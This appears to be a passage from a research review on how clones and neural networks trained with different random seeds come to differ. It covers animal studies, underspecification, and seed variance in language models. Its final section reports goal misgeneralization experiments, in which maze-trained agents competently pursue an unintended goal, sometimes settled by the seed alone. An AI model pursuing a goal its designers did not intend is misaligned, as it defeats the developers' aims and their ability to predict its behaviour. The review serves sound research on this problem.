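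The difference depended largely on a group of visual neurons called dorsal cluster neurons, which link the two sides of the brain. A fly has between 22 and 68 of them. While the brain develops, random interactions between cells determine which of two target areas each neuron reaches, so one of these areas, the medulla, may receive more fibres on one side of the brain than on the other. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked a narrower path. The correlation between asymmetry and path width was −0.67, which corresponds to 45% of the variation in path width. Since a fly's scores correlate at only about 0.75 across tests, the wiring may account for about 60% of the stable differences (0.45/0.75).

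Linneweber and colleagues also tested whether the wiring causes the behaviour. Silencing the neurons removed the correlation, and increasing the wiring's asymmetry made flies orient better. Covering one eye, which makes a fly's visual input lopsided, also narrowed its path.

Heredity did not seem to explain the differences. The researchers bred from the flies with the narrowest and the widest paths, and the two sets of offspring did not differ. Flies within each of two inbred strains also varied at least as much as ordinary laboratory flies. The breeding test used only three pairs from each extreme, so it could have missed a small genetic influence.

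This is strong evidence that random wiring is a cause, because the pattern is in place by adulthood and does not change afterwards. However, the flies approached the same stripes and differed in how they reached them. The experiment shows that developmental noise can produce stable differences in behaviour, but not that it can give animals different goals.

TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, an account of the research for general readers, adds that human brains use the same cellular mechanisms, so similar chance processes may help explain why identical twins differ.

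### Clonal fish raised alone

The Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish, clones itself in nature. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but the sperm contributes no DNA. The young need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born, which they can't do with mice.

*Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) describes an experiment on 94 genetically identical mollies. About a third lived alone from birth, and the others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four before living alone. Sponge dividers between the fish's compartments let water through, because complete isolation can make fish behave abnormally. At seven weeks, the researchers filmed each fish four times in the same round tank and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

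Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance swum. Time spent in a group made no significant difference, though if anything the fish with the most company varied least. The clones also varied about as much as genetically diverse fish of a related species had in a similar test. Clones can therefore become different without company, at least in how active they are.

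Five years later, some of the same researchers tried to find when the differences begin. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) placed newborn mollies in separate compartments and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. They obtained complete records for 26 fish, with about 924,000 photographs of each.

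The repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day (95% credible interval 0.48 to 0.80). Fish that swam faster than others in the first week also tended to do so in the tenth. The differences between fish widened steadily over those weeks, and neither body size nor growth explained them. If the differences existed at birth, something earlier must have caused them, such as the mother's hormones, chemical tags on the DNA or chance events during development.

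The first-day figure compares different hours of a single day, so a fish that the net had frightened more than the others might have swum slowly all day. Fright wouldn't explain why early behaviour predicted behaviour ten weeks later, unless its effect lasted. The cameras also recorded each fish in its own compartment, so a permanent difference between compartments, such as slightly brighter light in one, would have looked like a permanent difference between the fish. The 2017 experiment avoids that problem because it tested every fish in the same tank.

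A larger study of the first weeks had different results. *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) tracked 107 clonal mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. Some lived in water flowing from a predatory fish's tank. Twice a week, the researchers fed the predator a small molly of another species, which released alarm chemicals into the water. The exposed fish swam more slowly and spent more time near their refuge, but they differed from one another about as much as the unexposed fish did.

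Repeatability started low in both groups and rose with age. For swimming speed, it stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, whereas the 2022 study found values above 0.4 throughout the first month. Gallagher and colleagues think that having more fish and more mothers let them separate individual differences from family differences more accurately. The mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variation in speed, and stable differences between individual fish accounted for only 6%. For time spent near the refuge, the mother's identity accounted for 2% of the variation and stable individual differences for 27%.

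The large effect of the mother is puzzling because the mothers were also clones and had lived in similar conditions. A mother's swimming speed did not predict her offspring's. The nutrients or hormones in her eggs might explain the effect, but so might her offspring's shared date of birth. The researchers adjusted speeds for the time of year by sorting the fish into four batches, which might not remove every effect specific to one brood.

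Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth, partly because the threat of a predator did not change how much the fish differed. That reasoning is weak, since a process that acts after birth could produce equally large differences in fish with and without the threat. The effect of the mother is better evidence of an influence before birth, but it makes whole families differ from one another, whereas the random differences Plomin has in mind should also appear between siblings.

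Differences between clones can last well beyond ten weeks. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,522 offspring in 152 broods, recorded over 280 days. Some females consistently produced larger young or larger broods than others, and these differences were linked to the mothers' behaviour early in life.

### Identical mice in one enclosure

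Julia Freund and colleagues gave identical mice a choice of surroundings, whereas researchers had kept the fish's surroundings as uniform as possible. In their 2013 experiment, they put 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months. According to National Geographic, the enclosure was about six feet high and contained tubes, nesting boxes and flower pots. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reproduces the paper with notes.

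The team measured how widely each mouse ranged with a quantity called roaming entropy. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of finding a mouse at antenna i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

before any rescaling. A mouse that never leaves one antenna scores 0. One that divides its time evenly between two antennas scores 1, and one that uses all 20 equally scores 4.3. A mouse can run a great deal and still score low if it keeps to the same few places.

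The researchers divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's scores. The variance between mice in these totals rose 22-fold from the first period to the last. Most of this increase could come from adding up the periods. If each mouse had stayed equally far above or below the average in every period, its total distance from the average would have quadrupled, and the variance would have risen 16-fold (4²) even though the mice had not become any more different.

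*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a follow-up, averaged the nightly scores of 38 mice within each of four blocks of 21 nights instead of using running totals, and the variance between individuals still increased. Some mice kept exploring a lot throughout, while others explored less and less as the enclosure became familiar. One mouse can thus remain curious about a place for weeks after its clone has lost interest, which is closer to a difference in preference than a difference in swimming speed is.

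In the 2013 experiment, mice that had ranged more widely by the end also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming could account for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. Early in the experiment, the correlation was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Exploring may promote the growth of neurons, new neurons may encourage exploration, or both may depend on something else. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open whether the new neurons help make the mice different.

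All 40 mice lived together, so their relationships could have made them more different. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* studied genetically identical mice in another large shared environment, called Souris City. These mice also grew more different over time in the places they used and in how much time they spent alone. The study linked social interaction to changes in the dopamine system, which helps animals learn from reward. If social interaction alters that system, clones that start with the same reward function may not continue to share it.

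### Feedback and accumulated chance

Freund's team proposed that small initial differences between animals lead them to have different experiences, which make them more different. For example, a slightly bolder mouse explores more, learns more about its enclosure and may become bolder still. Shard theory describes a similar feedback loop in people.

A simple equation shows how this differs from wiring that is fixed before birth. Let d be the difference between two clones in some behaviour, and let it change each week according to

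d<sub>new</sub> = (1 + g)d + ε

where g is the strength of the feedback and ε is the effect of new chance events. If early wiring settled everything, g and ε would both be zero and the difference would stay constant. If g is 0.1, an initial difference roughly doubles in seven weeks. For the twins who both keep singing in a choir, g is negative.

Differences widen even when g is zero if new chance events keep adding up, so the widening that Laskowski and colleagues treat as a sign of positive feedback in their fish could have arisen without it. Accumulated chance would also make the correlation between behaviour in one week and behaviour five weeks later grow stronger with age, as it did in their fish. If differences started at zero and grew only through equally large random changes each week, weeks 1 and 6 would correlate at √(1/6) = 0.41, and weeks 5 and 10 at √(5/10) = 0.71.

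In Freund's experiment, early differences between the mice did not significantly predict how they changed later (P = 0.074). If positive feedback had amplified the differences of the first few weeks, the mice that differed most at the start should also have diverged fastest. The result therefore gives little support to that idea, although a larger group might have shown a relationship. Feedback could still have amplified differences that arose later.

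Another test is to compare rich and plain surroundings, because an animal in a bare cage has few different experiences to seek out. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, kept 40 genetically identical mice in an enriched enclosure for three months and another 40 in standard cages. The enriched mice varied more in some traits but not in others. This suggests that opportunities for different experiences can make genetically identical animals differ more, though the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from luck in what each mouse encountered.

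A direct test of feedback through experience would stop an animal's behavior from affecting its experiences, for example by giving a cautious mouse the same experiences as a bold one, whatever it chose to do. If the two mice still became more different, feedback could not be the reason. None of these experiments included such a test, so they support random wiring more directly than they support feedback.

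Even so, the fish and mice had weeks in nearly the same surroundings to settle on the level of activity that suited them, and they grew more different. The theory that twins keep adjusting to the same reward function predicts that the animals would grow more alike, provided that their bodies and reward systems were the same. But nobody has shown that they were, and swimming speed may depend more on muscles and metabolism than on what a fish has learned to like.

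### Hidden differences in surroundings

Researchers can't make two tanks exactly alike. Bierbach and colleagues point out that their fish may have encountered slightly different temperatures, smells or distributions of food. The fish in the 2022 study also spent their first hours in the mother's tank, where something could have happened to one fish and not another.

Experiments on mice show that differences in upbringing can matter. *The rearing environment persistently modulates mouse phenotypes* found that genetically similar mice from different breeding facilities still differed in body weight and behaviour after moving to the same laboratory. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that natural differences in how inbred mothers cared for their pups were associated with differences in the pups' behaviour. A study that assumed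 these pups were all raised alike would have attributed some effects of maternal care to developmental noise.

The nine-banded armadillo could help researchers study differences that arise before birth. Its fertilised egg always splits, producing identical quadruplets that share one placenta. Leao and colleagues propose comparing the quadruplets' brains to see how much neuron numbers, connections and new mutations vary by chance. Researchers could also give two of the four to one foster mother and two to another, which would separate the effects of upbringing from differences already present at birth. Most of this work has not yet been done, although the biologist Eleanor Storrs measured how much quadruplets differ in other traits decades ago. Each quadruplet has its own umbilical cord, so their blood supplies may be unequal, as happens with some human twins who share a placenta.

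Even with better control, these experiments would provide limited evidence about human values. The researchers measured body weight, walking paths, swimming and exploration, and few of these reveal what an animal prefers. Time spent near a refuge may come closest, since it could reflect how a fish weighs safety against food. In a stronger test, clones would learn about several rewards under the same conditions, then choose among them in a new setting and again weeks later.

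## Networks trained on the same data with different seeds

Engineers can train hundreds of neural networks on the same examples, changing only the seed, and then test them on cases unlike any in the training data. The networks usually score almost the same on familiar cases, but on new ones they sometimes agree and sometimes differ enormously. Most of these experiments concern how networks classify or predict. Separate studies cover agents trained by reward and models trained to refuse requests.

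### Two rules that fit the same examples

The robots that trained with green charging pads show how chance can decide what a network learns. Suppose a very small network looks at an object and predicts how many points it is worth. Let x<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the object is a charging pad and 0 if it isn't, and let x<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the object is green and 0 if it isn't. The network's prediction is

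w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>

Every object in the training rooms is either a green pad, worth one point, or neither green nor a pad, worth nothing. The predictions are perfect whenever w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 1, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights.

The two features always appear together, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays as it was at the start. If the starting weights are a and b, training ends at

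w<sub>1</sub> = (1 + a − b)/2

w<sub>2</sub> = (1 − a + b)/2

A network that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3. One that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both predict the correct points for every object in the training rooms. But the first network predicts more points for a grey pad than for a green rug (0.7 against 0.3), while the second predicts more for the rug (0.8 against 0.2). More training in the same rooms would not change either network, because neither makes any errors there.

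D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Because the procedure has no criterion for choosing among these networks, incidental choices such as the seed determine which one it produces.

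Underspecification differs from misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis, so one would expect every run to learn to use it and to fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When the data are underspecified, runs fail in different ways, so engineers can detect the problem by training several copies and comparing them on unusual cases. D'Amour and colleagues did this with systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting illness from health records, and found signs of underspecification in all of them.

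### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him." All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

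All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 questions. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 questions and wrong on the same 526.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

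Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered the difference between subject and object. The copies differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, rather than dividing into those that had learned English grammar and those that had not. They were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and most of the variation was in the sixth.

Other researchers had already found large differences between runs, but with artificial data. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. All 50 networks scored above 99% on familiar examples, but their scores on one set of new examples ranged from near 0% to over 90%. The BERT result showed that runs can also differ widely when trained on ordinary language data that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

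### Populations trained on an ambiguous rule

Artificial data are still useful because researchers can know exactly which rules fit the data. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small networks to sort strings of parentheses into two classes. They analysed the networks further in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

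Two rules fit every training example. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it matches. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. The counting rule accepts `())(`, which has two of each, but the nesting rule rejects it because the second closing parenthesis has no earlier opening one left to match. The researchers kept all strings on which the rules disagree out of training and tested the networks on 1,000 of them.

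The 270 networks were Transformers, the design behind current language models, with one, two or three layers. For each combination of settings, the researchers used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the examples. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The table shows their results on the new strings.

| Behaviour on new strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
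|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule every time | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Nesting rule at least 90% of the time | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Judged by the first symbol | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 75 | 72 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The number of layers and weight decay affected which rule a network learned, as well as the seed. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, made runs with the same number of layers more alike. It favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two, so neither rule was easier for every network.

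To compare the effects of starting weights and data order fairly, the researchers looked at three seeds for each. The two were about equally influential. Even within a given setting, changing either one often moved a network's score on the new strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

The 18 networks that judged by the first symbol accepted a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. That rule would get many familiar strings wrong, yet these networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but that it took over again on unfamiliar ones. Several other one-layer networks seemed to go through the same phase and then lose the rule. All 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained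 without weight decay, so 60% of the runs under those conditions ended with the rule. If this explanation is right, early training can affect how a network handles unfamiliar cases in ways that tests on familiar cases would not reveal.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design, behaved much more consistently. An LSTM reads a string one symbol at a time, updating a running memory. Every LSTM that learned the task scored above 60% by the nesting rule, and none learned the counting rule. This might be because a network with a running tally can easily detect when it falls below zero, whereas a Transformer compares all the positions at once. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights against at most 153,000, so their design may not fully explain the difference. The 2024 abstract describes the LSTMs as consistently learning the nesting rule, which is a little strong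 for scores that could be as low as 60%.

Training runs on the same data can therefore give different answers to a question for one kind of learner and nearly always the same answer for another. The result depends on both the data and the learner's built-in leanings, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias. McCoy and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from BERT. They thought that a learner with weak leanings could reach many equally good solutions, and that stronger leanings might be needed to make runs agree.

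### When chance acts

The butterfly-effect experiments described earlier showed that changing a single weight at the start of training can be enough to send two networks to different solutions, but that the same change later is not. In their main tests, Kwok and colleagues tracked how quickly this sensitivity fades in a small image classifier. Their main measure was the barrier, the rise in loss along a straight line between the weights of the two trained networks.

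A change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller barrier than the same change at the start. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, produced any barrier. Making the networks wider and shallower and starting training more gently made them less sensitive, but nothing the researchers tried removed the early sensitivity entirely.

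A barrier could appear even between two networks that compute the same function, if their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to rule this out by rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found an alignment that theirs missed. They also found that the distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system, so "butterfly effect" is a loose description.

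It seems to matter little what gives the first push. In one set of tests, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights under three conditions. When both the starting weights and the data order varied, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources had made separate contributions, together they should have produced

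√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105

Either source alone produced nearly all of the spread, as expected if any small disturbance at the start is enough to make a run diverge from the others. However, the standard deviations are rough estimates because each condition had only five models.

Language models trained with different seeds also diverge for part of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared runs by how differently they predicted the next word in the same text. For the first 16 steps, the predictions hardly changed. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the surrounding words. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest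 never did.

Training lasted 143,000 steps, so the sharp divergence was over within the first 1.4%. Every run kept getting better at the same prediction task the whole time, even as the runs diverged from each other.

The runs ended up with fairly similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". Their predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more, and their predictions for rare words differed more after training than before it. Common words appear in many examples, so the networks get a lot of evidence about how to use them, while predictions for rare words depend more on chance.

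Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones, yet the 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pre-trained weights and still differed by up to 66 points. Both results can hold because the two experiments measured different things. Two networks can be close by the measures that Kwok and colleagues used and still differ on a kind of sentence that makes up almost none of the training data.

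### The case that variation is harmless

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024), first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, makes the most careful argument against worrying about seeds. Jordan accepts that training is extremely sensitive to small disturbances, and repeated an earlier experiment by Summers and Dinneen that showed this, but argues that the resulting differences in quality are mostly an illusion created by small test sets.

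Jordan trained a network 60,000 times with different seeds to recognise small pictures of ten kinds of object. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. To test whether some seeds produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and checked whether the runs that did best on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited supply of test pictures the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points.

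Errors on different pictures were nearly independent. In one pair of pictures, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If these results were independent, 22.0% of runs would have got both right. The actual figure was 21.8%.

Jordan also argued that some variation is unavoidable, because groups of identically trained networks tend to be calibrated. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and a share q of runs label a certain blurry picture a cat. Calibration means that among all pictures that a share q of runs call cats, a share q really are cats. On such pictures, a run's average error rate is

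q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

while the variance from run to run in whether it gets a given picture right is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the score on a test of n pictures is therefore

error rate/(2n)

With an error rate of 4% and 2,000 pictures, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, even if no seed is truly better than another. Jordan checked the formula on 511 tasks of this kind, and it predicted the observed variation almost perfectly.

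Jordan's conclusions and those of McCoy and colleagues can both be true. Jordan's main result concerns tests whose cases resemble the training data, and the BERT copies also scored almost the same on ordinary test questions. Jordan names two exceptions. The first is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a different task, the true standard deviation was about 2 percentage points, ten times that of the smaller version. The second is test data that differ in kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on a large collection of photographs and tested them on three such collections, which included sketches and other artistic renditions. The variance between runs was at least six times as large as on ordinary photographs.

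The arithmetic of averages helps to explain this. Suppose that each run gets each of n cases right with probability p, and that success on one case correlates with success on another at ρ across runs. The variance of the score is

p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With 1,000 cases and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points if ρ is 0, as it nearly was for Jordan's pictures, because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out. The standard deviation rises to 50 points if ρ is 1. This is roughly the case when a single choice of rule decides every answer, as with the networks that used the counting rule on all 1,000 test strings.

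The variation between seeds is also "harmless" only on average. Earlier work that Jordan draws on found that two runs disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, which would be about one picture in 18 for Jordan's networks. Someone choosing between two such networks can safely ignore the seed, but the seed determines the answer for the pictures on which they disagree.

### Differences that later training brings out

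Some differences between training runs appear only when the networks learn something new. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to infer the cities' relative positions. Only the starting weights and the data order varied.

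The researchers then taught every network to give the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups.

After the first stage, the losses of all 278 networks fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 networks scored 0.30 or more, and the researchers classed 216 as failures. Loss was little help in identifying the most accurate networks. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the best 15, about as many as a random draw would give. Most of the failures did well on the new task when all the cities came from the same group.

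In Yang and Park's experiment, a good result depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order, not on either alone. They took ten runs and paired each run's starting weights with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance didn't predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights.

They also repeated the second stage of training 14 times for each of seven networks. The seed of this stage mattered much less than the seed of the first, except in networks near the borderline between success and failure. The BERT copies may have been near that borderline on swapped sentences, since they shared their first stage and still varied widely.

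To find out where the difference lay, Yang and Park tried to make two of the failed networks more like one of the best. Training them to imitate its predictions raised their agreement with it from 81% to about 84%, but they did no better on the mixed test afterwards. Training them to reproduce its internal activity raised their scores from the bottom of the range to 0.28 and 0.27. Two networks can thus make nearly the same predictions and still respond very differently to the same later training. The improved scores were still well below the 0.90 reached by networks given the true coordinates, although that result came from a separately built version of the experiment.

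### Larger networks and more varied data

These experiments mostly used small networks, so the differences might disappear in larger ones. The main resource for checking this is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of language models with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Training was largely stable at every size. Only two of the 50 runs had abnormal accuracy, and both were at the largest size and had sudden jumps in loss during training. But runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they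 agreed on 62.5%.

The researchers also tested for gender stereotypes, which are closer to values than most of what these studies measure. The results varied a good deal between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Measurement error causes the same problem in twin surveys.

Size helps with some skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the PolyPythias to study simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Among the smaller models, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned it. Larger models learned it sooner on average, though the exact moment still varied with the seed.

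Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in somewhat larger models. To avoid training from scratch, they replaced the last layers of existing models with random weights and retrained each model with 80 different seeds. With 500 million weights, the runs split into two groups, one that could answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and one that could not. With 1.5 billion weights and the same data, all the runs could. Zhao and colleagues argue that when ability jumps suddenly at a certain size, the share of seeds that succeed is often rising gradually.

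In these cases, one outcome was plainly better by the standard of the training data, and larger networks found it more reliably. The result was different when two rules fitted the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using only examples where moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one, as they do for "The dog will chase the cat that can swim". For "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

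Three-layer models were inconsistent, and most followed the correct rule about 70% of the time. With six layers, most runs followed it every time, but some followed the wrong rule every time. Adding layers made each model more consistent but made the runs differ more from one another. Six layers is very small, so this doesn't show that the same would happen in a modern language model.

Other results also suggest that size alone does not remove the effect of the seed. Yang and Park taught PolyPythias models separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds for models with 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million. The larger models did better overall but varied more across seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion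 weights, trained with eight seeds on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varied greatly in accuracy on several standard tests, even when the data order was the same and only the starting weights differed.

More data should make the networks agree only if it distinguishes between the solutions that fit the existing data. In the robots' case, another million green pads would not change either network. A single grey pad worth one point would require w<sub>1</sub> to be 1, and therefore w<sub>2</sub> to be 0, so with enough training every seed would reach the same solution.

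An experiment by Jordan supports the idea that the variety of training data matters more than its quantity for making runs consistent. Jordan trained some networks on a full set of unaltered pictures and others on a fifth of those pictures, enlarged by flipping or shifting them. Both groups were about 87.5% accurate, but the variance between runs was more than 3.5 times as large in the group trained on unaltered pictures.

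Zhao and colleagues also varied the training data. In the multiple-choice experiment, nearly all of the smaller model's runs failed when 5% of the data was multiple-choice questions. At 10%, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and above 20% they all succeeded. In the experiment on forming questions, they kept the training questions ambiguous but added other sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When only 10% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned it and others learned the wrong one. Even when all of them favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one, possibly because the sentences were too similar.

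The cost of training has kept these populations small. For that reason, Van der Wal and colleagues trained no models larger than 410 million weights. They mention another team that trained ten models of 7 billion weights with different seeds but has not released the checkpoints it saved during training.

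## Goals and refusals across repeated training runs

Reinforcement learning agents offer a more direct test of whether reward determines values than networks trained to classify or predict. Researchers can give every agent the same reward function, vary the seed, and see what each one pursues when it has a choice. So far they have done this mostly with small agents in simple mazes. They have also compared how separately trained copies of language models refuse harmful requests, answer political questions and misbehave.

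### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one experiment, they trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

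In another experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then placed it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The reward function didn't determine which choice was right, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

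Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. That would suggest that the reward, the training mazes and the agent's design together determine the goal, even if it is the wrong one. A follow-up paper, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), tested this with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million trials.

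Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a weakness in the original maze. The agent received a shrunken picture of it, in which the line was invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line. They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, which also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

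Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each with a different seed, and tested them in the same 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could distinguish agents with a different goal from agents that had lost their skill. Agents sometimes cross one object on the way to another, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

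When 100 agents trained with different random seeds chose between a red line and a yellow gem in a maze, most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. The same agents disagreed much more when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many preferred the green line and others the yellow gem, so changing the seed was enough to reverse an agent's preference. Most agents still moved through the maze competently.

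This happens because the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find yellow lines using either grid, and both methods earn the same reward. A green line barely shows up in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem. The line and the gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that relies on it may choose the line for its shape.

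Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was an arbitrary choice of grid.

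The background textures in the first mazes also seem to explain why the original test gave such consistent results. The textures were not equally bright in the three grids, and when the researchers removed them, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Agents that agree on one pair of objects can disagree on another, so the consistent results that Langosco and colleagues reported do not show that their agents had all learned the same goal.

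The explanation does not fit the results for another 100 agents, which learned to reach a red line on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to agree because the line is visible only in the red grid, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not say why. Both objects are visible in the red grid, so these agents may really have differed over whether colour or shape mattered.

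### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three grids and so gives an agent more ways to find it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Agent-2875 clearly preferred purple lines but did worse than chance when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

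A search through thousands of measurements will turn up some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismissed one agent's circular preferences as a statistical accident. Agent-439's preference is harder to explain that way because it held over 1,000 mazes. This suggests that a developer who trains an agent once has a small chance of getting one whose goal differs from that of nearly every other agent the same procedure would produce.

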